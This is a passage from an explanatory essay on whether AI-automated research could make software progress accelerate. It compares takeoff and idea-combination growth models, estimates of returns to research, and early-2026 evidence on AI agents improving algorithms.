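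This evidence doesn't show that r should fall in equal steps. Davidson and Houlden write that the assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far below the ceiling, if further progress needs massive experiments that nobody has the compute to run, or they might stay near their present level until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. In both cases r stays level or falls. They don't consider a path on which r rises before it falls, although such a path would also reach zero at the ceiling.

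One limitation they acknowledge is that the rule leaves out the possibility that "superhuman AI unlocks qualitatively new forms of progress" amounting to a radical paradigm shift. The model also leaves out the opposite possibility, that the current paradigm stops producing gains soon after AI takes over the research. They conclude that the model understates the chances of both extremes. Burtsev's model includes new paradigms, which move the frontier outwards and make research easier again.

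Davidson and Houlden treat the arrival of automated researchers separately from r. They define it as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and assume that this makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. In their model this is a one-time gain. In a variant where the boost builds up over five years, r starts at 1.7, since the simulation begins before the research that would have lowered it to 1.2. (The results of both versions come up later, with the other evidence on takeoff speed.)

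### Returns in several sectors

All of this holds hardware fixed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, consider two more feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots manufacture more of them. They put r at around one for software, perhaps slightly higher, and above one for both chip loops.

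For chip design, they start from Davidson's estimate that r is about 5 and adjust it much as they did for software. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers r to 3. Better chips also let developers train smarter AI, which doubles r to 6. They then lower it to about 4 because easy improvements run out, and somewhat further in deference to experts who think current chip technology is near its limits. For chip manufacturing, they argue more directly that r is about one even before robots improve their own technology, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

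When several loops run together, Davidson and colleagues add up their r values, because the amount of AI research depends on software multiplied by hardware. The rule comes from work by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, which Houlden presented at a workshop in December 2024. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. Doubling cumulative research in both produces 0.7 doublings of software and 0.5 of hardware, or 1.2 doublings of AI labour. The two loops together can therefore sustain acceleration, though neither could alone.

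The total can therefore rise as AI takes over more sectors, even if no sector's own returns improve. This mechanism differs from the three channels and does not help a software intelligence explosion, where compute is fixed.

Direct spillovers between sectors could strengthen the feedback further. The ImageNet adjustment suggests that larger hardware opens up new algorithms, so at least part of the cut from 3 to 1.7 should not apply where chips improve alongside software. But Davidson and colleagues note that if extra intelligence turns out not to help research much, every loop weakens at once. They take this as a reason to put more weight on both extremes, very fast acceleration and none at all.

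### Milestones and research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in 2025. According to Davidson and Houlden, its forecast relies less on estimates of r and more on estimates of how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without help from AI. The forecasters then estimate how much AI speeds up the work at each stage.

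The forecast's milestones include a superhuman coder, projected to make progress 5 times as fast, and a superhuman AI researcher, projected to make it 417 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden explain that the superhuman coder matches the best people at programming but lags behind them in research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. The superhuman researcher replaces the abilities of the best human researcher, whom they expect to be worth far more than 30 average ones.

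Suppose people working alone would need three years for the stage after the superhuman coder and a hundred years for the stage after the superhuman researcher. At these speeds, the earlier stage takes about seven months and the later one about three months. Progress accelerates as long as research speed grows by a larger factor between stages than the human research time does. Here, speed grows about 83-fold. The parameter r is based on the same comparison, but over doublings instead of milestones of unequal size.

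Models that use milestones can account for research taste better than models that use a smooth curve, because the speed-up can jump when AI gains a new ability. The jump alone doesn't show that returns have risen, because it would be a one-time gain if AI's taste rose to the level of the best people and then stopped improving.

### The models compared

The table groups the models by form and shows where each allows a lower β, a higher ε or a higher λ.

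| Model | Form | What happens to r | Channels it could represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* | Production functions for hardware and software research, with bottlenecks set by ρ | Feedback strengthens with automation and weakens as bottlenecks bite | Higher ε, through automation or a positive ρ |
| Eth and Davidson | Each doubling of cumulative research gives r doublings of software | Constant in the examples, zero at physical limits | None while r is constant |
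| Davidson and Houlden | The same, with a constant subtracted from r at each doubling | Falls from between 0.4 and 3.6 to zero | Lower β, but only if the rule let r rise for a time; λ and ε don't change within a run |
| Davidson and colleagues | One r for each feedback loop, added together | The total rises as AI takes over more sectors, while each r eventually falls | None within software |
| *AI 2027* | Human research time divided by the AI speed-up at each milestone | No r | New ideas as less human research time; better taste or parallel work as a larger speed-up |

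## When new ideas open up further ideas

None of the takeoff models above lets β fall as software improves. Economists and theoretical biologists have studied one reason it might. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs yields something useful, every discovery should make the next one easier.

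If each pair of known ideas has the same small chance of producing a new idea in any given year, the number of new ideas per year is roughly proportional to A², where A is the number of known ideas. The growth rate of A then rises in proportion to A. This corresponds to a β of −1 in the law of motion, and progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers never changed. This β is for ideas, and it equals the β for software only if software improves in proportion to the number of ideas. Economists who build growth models on combinations of ideas have had to explain why growth doesn't explode this way, and their explanations have different consequences for β.

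### Too many pairs to test

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compares research to plant breeding at an agricultural station, where crossing existing plants produces new varieties that can then be crossed themselves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) retells one of his examples, in which Thomas Edison arrived at domestic electric lighting by combining his light bulb with the way gas companies already distributed gas to homes.

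Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, since potential ideas are abundant. For example, a laboratory with 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs to choose from but can test only 1,000 a year. If 1% of those work, it finds 10 new ideas and its stock grows by 10%. With 200 ideas, it has 19,900 pairs, but it still tests 1,000 and finds 10, so its stock grows by only 5%. Doubling the stock halves the growth rate, so β equals 1.

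AI could test more pairs, but testing is research, so the extra capacity counts as research input R and affects progress through ε. If capacity grew in proportion to the stock of ideas, the laboratory would keep growing at 10% a year, with β still at 1 and r at 1. The larger pool of pairs would lower β only if the laboratory could tell in advance which pairs were promising. It could then test the best 1,000 of 19,900, which should be better than the best 1,000 of 4,950.

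Testing limits research more in some fields than in others. The economist Alexander Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing them. AI can already screen billions of candidate drug molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug, so the trials are now the bottleneck. Oettl points out that nearly all of the work in software is digital, and AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times. Testing limits AI research more than ordinary programming, because trying a new training method at scale uses a lot of compute.

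Oettl writes research productivity as the product of the productivities of the four stages. Taken literally, this formula has no bottleneck, because a tenfold improvement in design would make research ten times as productive however slow the tests were. The gain would also happen only once. Slow tests would cancel it only if progress depended on the slowest stage, as it does in the laboratory.

### How good the best idea is

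Counting ideas does not measure their quality. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, models ideas as recipes that include or omit each of N ingredients. There are 2^N possible recipes, or about a thousand from 10 ingredients and a million from 20. Each recipe's quality is drawn at random from the same distribution. When the economist Paul Romer presented calculations of this kind at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations were like "chicken ice cream". In Jones's model, most recipes can be useless, and people use only the best one they have found.

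After researchers have tested K recipes, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1 in K, whatever the distribution of recipe quality. The size of the improvement depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly recipes become rarer as quality rises. In a thin tail, outstanding recipes are so rare that each record is only slightly better than the last. If quality has an exponential distribution, for instance, the best of a thousand recipes is about 7.5 times as good as the average one, and the best of a million is about 14.4 times as good, so testing a thousand times as many recipes does not quite double the quality of the best one.

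The rapid growth in combinations therefore roughly offsets the scarcity of good ones, and the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. In Jones's model, that number grows exponentially because the population of researchers does, so productivity also grows exponentially, at a steady rate, even though the number of recipes grows far faster.

The result changes if the distribution of recipe quality has a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are much less rare. One example is the Pareto distribution, which describes city sizes and incomes. If the chance of exceeding a given quality falls with the square of that quality, a thousandfold increase in recipes makes the best one about 32 times better. Productivity then grows explosively if the number of ingredients keeps growing exponentially.

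The table shows the β obtained by substituting Jones's formulas into the law of motion, where S is the quality of the best recipe. The third column assumes, as Jones does, that a researcher who tests a new ingredient learns the quality of every recipe containing it. The last column assumes instead that each researcher can test only a fixed number of recipes a year, as in the laboratory example with pairs.

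| Distribution of quality, from thinnest tail to fattest | Best recipe grows with | β when researchers test whole ingredients | β when researchers test single recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | log N | Rises without limit | Rises without limit |
| Normal | √N | 2 | Rises without limit |
| Exponential | N | 1 | Rises without limit |
| Lognormal | e^√N | Falls towards 0 | Rises without limit |
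| Pareto with exponent k | 2^(N/k) | 0 | k |

With a normal or exponential distribution, β stays constant even when researchers can take advantage of every combination. If λ is 0.6 and ε is 1, r is 0.6 in the exponential case and 0.3 in the normal case. Jones also allows testing to become easier as the list of ingredients grows, which would lower both values of β by the same proportion but leave them positive and constant.

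If recipe quality follows a lognormal distribution, r rises as the best recipe improves. (A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm has a normal distribution, as when quality comes from multiplying many independent factors.) β is roughly one divided by the natural logarithm of how many times better the best recipe is than a typical one. When the best recipe is a thousand times better, β is about 0.14 and r is about 4. When it is a million times better, β is about 0.07 and r is about 8. But r rises only if researchers can test whole ingredients. If they have to test recipes one at a time, ideas get harder to find at an ever steeper rate.

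Jones considers the objection that nobody could evaluate so many recipes. He replies that researchers can immediately dismiss bad ones like chicken ice cream and need to spend time only on the good ones. Chess grandmasters similarly pick out a strong move from an enormous number of possible lines. In the simplest version of his model, the number of record-breaking ideas grows in proportion to the number of researchers, so each researcher has a constant number to examine. The reply is less convincing for AI software, where researchers often can't tell how well a plausible training method works until they run it.

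Patents offer evidence on the shape of the tail. If researchers were drawing from a Pareto distribution at a rate proportional to their numbers, a constant flow of record-breaking ideas would produce steady growth. Patents to American inventors looked constant at about 40,000 in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But by 2019 the United States was granting 390,000 patents a year, 186,000 of them to domestic inventors. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents, those unlike earlier patents but related to later ones, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Economic growth did not speed up to match, so each new idea seems to have been a smaller proportional improvement, as a thin tail implies.

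Changes in patent law make the comparison less reliable, and the count of breakthroughs was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980. The data also cover technology in general, and AI algorithms could have a different tail. Jones's calculations assume that each recipe's quality is independent of the others', though recipes that share most of their ingredients probably perform alike. He expects similar results if the correlation declines quickly.

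### The burden of knowledge

Researchers can only combine ideas that they know about or can find. This becomes harder as the frontier advances, because one person can master a smaller share of what there is to know and useful combinations increasingly span more than one person's expertise. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the recipes model) called this the burden of knowledge in 2009. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, cite as signs of this burden that people finish their doctorates later and that research teams have grown.

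The burden of knowledge offers a different explanation of why ideas get harder to find. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) contrasts it with "fishing out", in which useful combinations are limited and researchers take the easy ones first. If fishing out is the cause, reading more widely won't help much, and researchers have to wait for a new principle that makes fresh combinations possible. If the burden of knowledge is the cause, useful combinations may be growing in number while people get worse at finding them. In that case, an AI system that could draw on the whole literature might lower β. A measured β combines the two effects, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

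Agrawal and colleagues give each effect its own exponent:

new ideas per year = constant × R^λ × (Z^θ − 1) / θ, where Z = 2^(A^φ)

The exponent φ (phi) represents access to knowledge. One researcher can use A^φ out of A ideas. With φ at 0.5, a researcher can use 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1%, but only 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%. Z is the number of combinations a researcher can make from the ideas they can use.

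The exponent θ (theta) represents discovery. Once Z is large, 1% more combinations lead to about θ% more discoveries. Agrawal and colleagues interpret a θ of zero as purely local search, in which researchers start from something that works and change one component at a time. The number of things to try then grows only with the number of ideas they can use. A positive θ means researchers can search part of the much larger space of combinations. AI search tools would raise φ by finding relevant papers, and deep learning would raise θ by predicting which combinations will work.

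The elasticity of discovery with respect to A, the percentage rise in new ideas per year when the stock of ideas rises by 1%, follows from the formula:

elasticity = φ × u / (1 − e^(−u)), where u = θ × ln 2 × A^φ

The growth rate is the yearly number of new ideas divided by A, so β is one minus this elasticity. The table uses φ = 0.5, θ = 0.01, λ = 0.6 and ε = 1. The last column holds the number of researchers fixed and sets the initial growth rate to 100.

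| Ideas | Ideas within one researcher's reach | Elasticity | β | λε − β | Growth rate with fixed research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 1.23 | −0.23 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3.47 | −2.47 | 3.07 | 143 |

β hardly changes as the stock of ideas grows from 100 to 1,000. It turns negative at about 53,000 ideas, and at a million, each 1% increase in the stock raises the yearly number of discoveries by about 3.5%. The growth rate falls by about 90% before β turns negative. An economist watching this field would see ideas getting harder to find until then, and could easily mistake β for a positive constant.

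The model can't predict when a real field would reach the turn, because the timing depends on how someone counts ideas. Counting three ideas per paper instead of one would put the same field three times further along. The timing depends just as much on the value chosen for θ, which nobody has measured for AI research.

Raising either exponent makes the turn come earlier. If AI search tools raised φ from 0.5 to 0.6, β at 100 ideas would fall from 0.48 to 0.37 and the turn would come at about 4,800 ideas. If better prediction raised θ from 0.01 to 0.1, β at 100 ideas would fall to 0.31 and the turn would come at about 530. Agrawal and colleagues note that the exponents reinforce each other, since the ability to search a space is more useful when the space is larger.

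Better access to ideas raises φ, and so lowers β, only if it helps researchers more as the literature grows. Suppose an AI tool lets every researcher use twice as many ideas as before, whatever the size of the literature. With θ at zero, discoveries come twice as fast, but β stays at 0.5, so the gain is one-time. Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6, by contrast, increases the number of ideas a researcher can use from 10 to about 16 when there are 100 in all, and from 1,000 to about 4,000 when there are a million.

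At the extreme, an AI system that could use everything its field had produced would have φ equal to one. β would then be zero even with purely local search, and negative for any positive θ. This is the result most favourable to the idea that AI raises r by opening up new ideas. It assumes that having access to an idea is as good as understanding when to use it.

### A long plateau, then an explosion

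Kauffman and his collaborators turned the adjacent possible into an equation. *The TAP equation* (2022) (the initials stand for the theory of the adjacent possible) describes how the number of existing objects, M, changes from one period to the next. In words:

next M = (1 − μ) × M + α₁ × M + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × triples + …

The series continues up to combinations of everything that exists. The symbol μ is the share of objects that disappear each period. Each α is the chance that a combination of a given size produces something new, and it shrinks as the size increases because larger combinations are harder to put together.

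Suppose there are 10 objects and nothing disappears. Each year, a single object has a 1% chance of leading to a new one, a pair has a 0.01% chance, and each additional object in a combination makes success a hundred times less likely. If growth is continuous, the number of objects, M, takes about 190 years to go from 10 to 100, another 46 years to reach 500, and less than a year more to become infinite. When the equation advances in yearly steps, M stays finite at every step but soon becomes extremely large, which *The TAP equation* treats as an artefact of using steps.

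*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives an exact date for the explosion in a simpler continuous version of the model. Each extra object at the start halves the waiting time, so half of the wait passes before the first new object appears, and half of the remainder before the second. An observer would see almost nothing happen for most of that time.

With the probabilities from the 10-object example, the TAP equation is the same, apart from a constant factor, as the formula of Agrawal and colleagues with φ equal to one and θ fixed at about 0.014. It never goes through a period of worsening returns because its β is close to zero at the start and negative from then on. Progress is slow on the plateau because there are few objects to combine, not because new ones are getting harder to find.

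One objection is that the equation counts all possible combinations, though most are useless. Its proponents have partly accounted for this. *Biocosmology* (2022), which Kauffman co-wrote, uses the shrinking α values to reflect the difficulty of combining more elements, and μ to remove combinations that fail. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 2019 version by Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman in which each pair has only some probability of producing a new component, and each triple has a lower probability.

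These replies allow for useless combinations but not for a falling success rate. If one pair in 10,000 works, however many pairs there are, the number of useful pairs explodes along with the number of useless ones. Growth stays bounded only if the share that works falls fast enough as the stock grows. The equation also leaves out how good each new object is, so the number of objects could explode even if each invention were barely better than the last.

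Losses can have a larger effect. If 2% of the objects in the example disappeared each year, a stock of fewer than about 127 would shrink, while a larger one would still explode. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* also describes research in which older elements gradually lose the ability to form new combinations, which in some cases prevents the explosion altogether.

Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, adds resource limits. In his equation, existing knowledge speeds the production of new knowledge, which would grow explosively without limits, but energy and other inputs cap the rate of production, and obsolescence and misinformation reduce it. In one scenario, a civilisation that starts at 10% of the cap climbs to 95%, while one that starts at 5% declines until it produces nothing new. Dolgonosov, an independent researcher, expects AI to strengthen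 both the feedback and the forces that slow it. He acknowledges that the data needed to calibrate a version of the model in which these strengths change don't yet exist.

Supporters of the TAP equation point out that technology grew slowly for thousands of years before the industrial revolution. Koppl and colleagues offer the equation as a possible explanation for that revolution, and Weitzman had earlier remarked that combinatorial innovation seemed to fit the historical pattern. But the pattern is weak evidence for β below zero, because growth could also have accelerated when a larger population supplied more inventors. Recent history also looks less like an explosion. Agrawal and colleagues cite Robert Gordon's finding that American total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 but by only 0.40% a year between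 2004 and 2014.

### Whether AI would use the wider space

Researchers may not pursue distant combinations even if they are valuable. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms choose how different the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often, but successful ones bring larger advances and more profit, and give later researchers more to build on. AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones.

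AI's help with research should encourage firms to combine less similar ideas, and at low levels of automation it can. But AI also helps competitors, so a firm that makes a breakthrough can expect a rival to overtake it sooner, leaving less time to profit from it. Under certain conditions, once AI performs a large enough share of research tasks, this threat outweighs the help AI gives a firm's own research, and firms go back to combining similar ideas. Growth may still rise because small advances come more often, but in one of the paper's simulations it peaks and then slows.

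The model has no β that changes with capability, and it takes the share of automated tasks as given. But it does show that an expanding space of ideas can go unused for commercial reasons. This effect would probably be weaker for an AI developer with a long lead than for several developers racing each other.

Bazzichi and colleagues contrast their result with two models by Joshua Gans, in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. In these models, weak AI encourages incremental work, and only highly capable AI leads scientists to explore. But exploration spreads knowledge more thinly, which can slow growth even though each scientist has become more productive. More exploratory research therefore does not guarantee a lower β.

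Evidence from science so far suggests that AI has mostly deepened existing fields. In the health sciences, Bianchini et al. found that papers using deep learning were less likely than others to combine knowledge from journals that researchers rarely cite together. Those papers also received more citations on average, and their citation counts varied more. Both Oettl and Bazzichi et al. report a later study of 41 million natural science papers by Hao et al. (2026). It found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics under study narrowed by 4.6%.

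AI has sometimes had the opposite effect. Bazzichi and colleagues cite work by Hill and Stein on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. All of this evidence comes from people using specialised tools, often where plentiful data drew them to familiar questions. Automated researchers might choose topics differently, and a narrower range of topics is at most an indirect sign of changes in β.

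### When an expanding space lowers β

A growing stock of ideas lowers β only if, as the stock grows, each unit of research yields more than it would have with a constant β. In the laboratory that can test 1,000 pairs a year, this requires the success rate to rise. If the rate stays at 1%, β is 1. If it rises by about 41% each time the stock doubles, β is 0.5, and if it doubles each time, β is zero. β is constant in each of these cases, so r would rise over time only if the success rate improved faster with later doublings than with earlier ones.

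In the formula of Agrawal and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether θ keeps up with the growing complexity of the search. They assume that complexity eventually overwhelms any discovery technology, so θ falls towards zero as ideas accumulate. They conclude that β then settles at 1 − φ, as in Charles Jones's original growth model. That conclusion requires u, which contains θ multiplied by A^φ, to stay small. Even with θ falling towards zero, u keeps growing if θ falls more slowly than A^φ rises.

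With φ at 0.5, θ has to halve each time the stock of ideas quadruples to keep u constant. If θ falls more slowly, β eventually turns negative, even though θ approaches zero. But that point may be too far away to matter. Suppose θ starts at 0.01 when there are 100 ideas and halves with every tenfold increase in the stock. β is still 0.45 at a million ideas and turns negative only at about 30 billion, compared with 53,000 when θ is fixed.

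New ideas also have to be good enough. If software doubles only once for every two doublings in the number of ideas, a β of 0.31 for ideas becomes 0.61 for software. In Jones's model, a lognormal distribution of recipe quality has a fat enough tail for β to fall as the best recipe improves, provided that researchers can evaluate whole families of recipes at once. Normal and exponential distributions have tails that are too thin, and the patent record suggests that technology as a whole has thin tails like these.

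None of these conditions requires AI to become more capable, and estimates of r from past software progress already include any effect a larger stock of ideas has on its own. More capable AI adds to that effect only if it raises φ or θ, or lets researchers judge many combinations from a single test. After full automation, it would keep raising r only if it continued to do at least one of these things as software improved, and only while software remained far enough from its ceiling.

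## Whether more capable AI researchers find ideas that others could not

A brilliant researcher may find an idea that a large team of ordinary ones never would. Smarter AI could therefore raise the feedback elasticity, ε, more than extra copies alone would, but r keeps rising only if later gains in ability help research more than earlier ones did. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Two of the model's developers also wrote METR's note.

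### Ideas that only the newest researcher can reach

Davidson and Houlden estimate r by counting a more capable AI as extra copies of a less capable one. In an online discussion of the estimate, a reader told Davidson that almost no data support this conversion for AI that surpasses people. The existing data show how progress changed as the number of human-level researchers grew. The reader argued that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances each month that no number of people working in parallel could match.

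The reader asked Davidson to imagine a bright person who could memorise and understand the entire internet. This person would approach AI research in a way nobody had tried, and might find many ideas that were easy to see with that approach but nearly impossible for anyone else to see. The same could happen each time a new AI became the most intelligent researcher in the world. Earlier researchers would have used up only the ideas that were easy for them, so their diminishing returns would be a poor guide to what the new AI could achieve.

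The argument is stronger in fields that depend on deep understanding, where many people can't easily replace one person who grasps something very complicated. The reader thought that machine learning currently depends less on understanding than other hard sciences do, but that superhuman researchers could change this, for instance by working out what happens inside neural networks.

Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter AI, since a developer that already had an enormous number of copies would gain less from adding more. But he replied that his method doesn't require many average researchers to match an exceptional one, because it starts by comparing researchers who differ only slightly. For example, raising researchers' productivity by one standard deviation might help as much as tripling their number, with either change making progress 1.5 times as fast.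 Davidson assumes that every further standard deviation also multiplies the speed of progress by 1.5, so between five and six of them produce a tenfold speed-up. It may be that no number of average researchers could achieve that speed-up, but the estimate is still right if each step helps as much as the one before.

The model counts these gains in ability as extra copies, and assumes that copies keep helping at the same rate however many there are. Davidson considers that assumption extremely unrealistic for actual copies but appropriate for gains in ability, and hopes that the two simplifications roughly cancel.

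Equal steps keep ε constant, provided that each step also takes the same number of software doublings. Five steps that each multiply the speed of progress by 1.5 make it 7.6 times as fast. If the multiplier rose steadily from 1.5 at the first step to 1.9 at the fifth, progress would be 14 times as fast. If it fell steadily from 1.5 to 1.1, progress would be 3.6 times as fast. A comparison between two ordinary researchers can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the first step.

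#### Two estimates of the gain

Davidson calculated that his median parameters imply a fourfold speed-up in research for every tenfold increase in effective training compute. A second method gave him a speed-up of only 2.2-fold. *AI 2027* had surveyed researchers at AI companies, and Davidson used their answers to estimate how much productivity would rise if top experts replaced median researchers. He combined this with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one.

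Because r is proportional to the logarithm of this speed-up, using the lower figure and changing nothing else would cut Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r from 1.2 to about 0.7, and progress would no longer accelerate.

Davidson took the gap as a sign that he may have given capability too much weight. But the lower figure could be too low, because Greenblatt assumed that developers would spend some of the extra compute on more copies and faster thinking. Combined with Davidson's other assumptions, the lower figure also implied that doubling the effective compute behind each AI researcher would help less than running twice as many of them, which Davidson doubted.

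Neither method covers abilities beyond the human range. Davidson agreed that the reader's argument is a reason to expect larger returns there, and suggested looking for early signs of them among the very best people. The *AI 2027* survey compared median researchers with top experts. If replacing the tenth-best researcher with the very best produced a similar speed-up, the return to a given gain in ability would rise steeply near the top. Davidson guessed that such a comparison would increase his estimate.

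Comparing AI researchers with the best human researchers could also mislead. The best researcher in a field often gets credit for a discovery that the second-best would have made a year later, so their achievements exaggerate the difference between them. AI developers would also run many copies of their best model, and all the copies would find the same ideas easy. The advantage of finding ideas that others could not would therefore last only until the copies had used those ideas up.

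### Each generation picks what it can reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe this process. They treat the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples at different heights. AI agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people search slowly at every height. The share of apples left on the tree is:

unpicked share = h × e^(−(P + G)) + (1 − h) × e^(−P)

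Here h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, P is how much people search, and G is how much the agents search. P and G are each spending multiplied by how fast that spending finds apples.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and, for the same money, find them ten times as fast as people do. The table shows what share of all the apples a developer finds by spending its entire budget on either agents or people.

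| Units of spending | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 38% | 26% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

The best plan is to spend the first 1.8 units on agents and everything after that on people. People then pick the same proportion of the remaining apples per unit of spending as they did before the agents, so the agents produce a one-time gain. Running the same agents again adds little, because few apples within their reach are left.

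The most that AI agents can contribute depends on the share of ideas they can't reach. If 60% of ideas are out of reach, agents can replace at most about 5 units of spending on people. That limit rises to 23 units if 10% are out of reach, and to 46 if 1% are.

#### Evidence from early 2026

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes from well-studied problems where agents have beaten the best human solution. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini models by 23%. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's early model GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, which included adjusting the constants in a standard training method,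 but he didn't regard them as ground-breaking research.

Cunningham and Shetty compare AI agents with people on a single problem, the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible. Since May 2024, entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new optimisation method called Muon, cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. AI systems helped with four recent records. One of these contributions replaced slow code with calls to faster libraries and saved about 1.2%, and another combined two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9%.

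These percentages exaggerate the gap, because Muon arrived when training still took half an hour, while the AI contributions came after people had made most of the time savings. The type of improvement is better evidence of a limit, since the agents applied standard techniques that work on many problems, while people were still inventing new ways for the model to process text in January 2026.

The mathematician Terence Tao has described a similar pattern in the Erdős problems, a long list of open mathematical questions. AI had helped solve about fifty of them, mostly the easiest, and about six hundred remained. Tao suggested that the next big advance in AI models might solve a few more.

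Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that agents in March 2026 could add a week to a month's worth of professional work to an optimised algorithm before they stopped making progress. They expect progress to look smoother than a series of jumps, partly because developers release new AI models often and human discoveries create openings for agents, though their model leaves out the effect of human discoveries. The estimate for early 2026 doesn't show how far later agents will get before they stop making progress.

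#### When one-time gains add up

A stronger generation of AI can pick apples that earlier ones couldn't reach. Cunningham and Shetty extend their model so that picking more apples makes the next generation taller. Suppose a new generation reaches 10 centimetres higher than the last, and each apple it picks adds 2 centimetres to its successor's reach. If there are 0.4 apples per centimetre, the new generation picks four, and later generations gain 8 centimetres, then 6.4, and so on, until progress stops after 50 centimetres in total. If there are 0.6 apples per centimetre, the next gains are 12, 14.4 and 17.3 centimetres, and progress sustains itself without people.

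In the second case each gain is 20% larger than the last, but the feedback is equally strong throughout because the apples are equally dense. It would strengthen only if apples became denser further up or each apple started to add more height. The reader's argument to Davidson is in effect a claim about the part of the tree above human reach, and past research can't show how many apples are there because nobody has been able to pick them.

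One-time gains can raise r if they recur, as in the earlier example of tenfold productivity gains. Suppose one copy of each new generation of AI is worth ten copies of the previous generation. The table starts from λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 and an ε of 1 from cheaper copies alone, and shows how r depends on how much software must improve to produce each generation.

| Software doublings per generation | ε | r |
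|---|---|---|
| No new generations | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.33 |

In every row, r is constant when averaged over many generations. It keeps rising only if each generation arrives after fewer doublings than the last or is worth more copies. If ideas become scarcer instead, so that successive generations take 5, 10 and then 20 doublings, r falls from 1.33 to 0.93.

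The gains count towards r only if better software produces them. Much of the improvement between past generations of AI came from larger training runs, which aren't possible if compute is fixed. METR measures an AI's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizon and training compute for the rest.

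### Capability and efficiency must both improve

Cunningham and Shetty assume that AI labour is plentiful and limited only by what it can reach. Tadepalli's model also limits the supply of AI labour. In this model, AI research consists of many tasks, and progress requires all of them. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency is the output that a unit of compute produces on a task AI can perform. Both improve with the general level of AI technology, while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed.

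Two limits apply to total research output:

research output ≤ L + X

research output ≤ L / m^(1/(1 − σ))

The table gives research output in Tadepalli's model as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone. L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI labour in human-researcher equivalents, and m is the share of tasks that only people can do. σ (sigma) measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another, and Tadepalli's baseline for it is 0.61.

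| AI labour per human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 315 | 7,800 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

If only efficiency improves, research speeds up until the tasks left to people eventually hold it back. If only capability improves, AI can take on more of the tasks, but AI labour soon runs short because the same compute has to cover them all. Large gains therefore require improvements in both efficiency and capability.

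Suppose that a 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the human-only share by μ% (mu). Tadepalli derives a separate return for each:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

A software intelligence explosion happens in the model only if both exceed one. In the long run, r is the lower of the two, because ε settles at the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). Faster capability gains therefore raise long-run r only if capability is the bottleneck.

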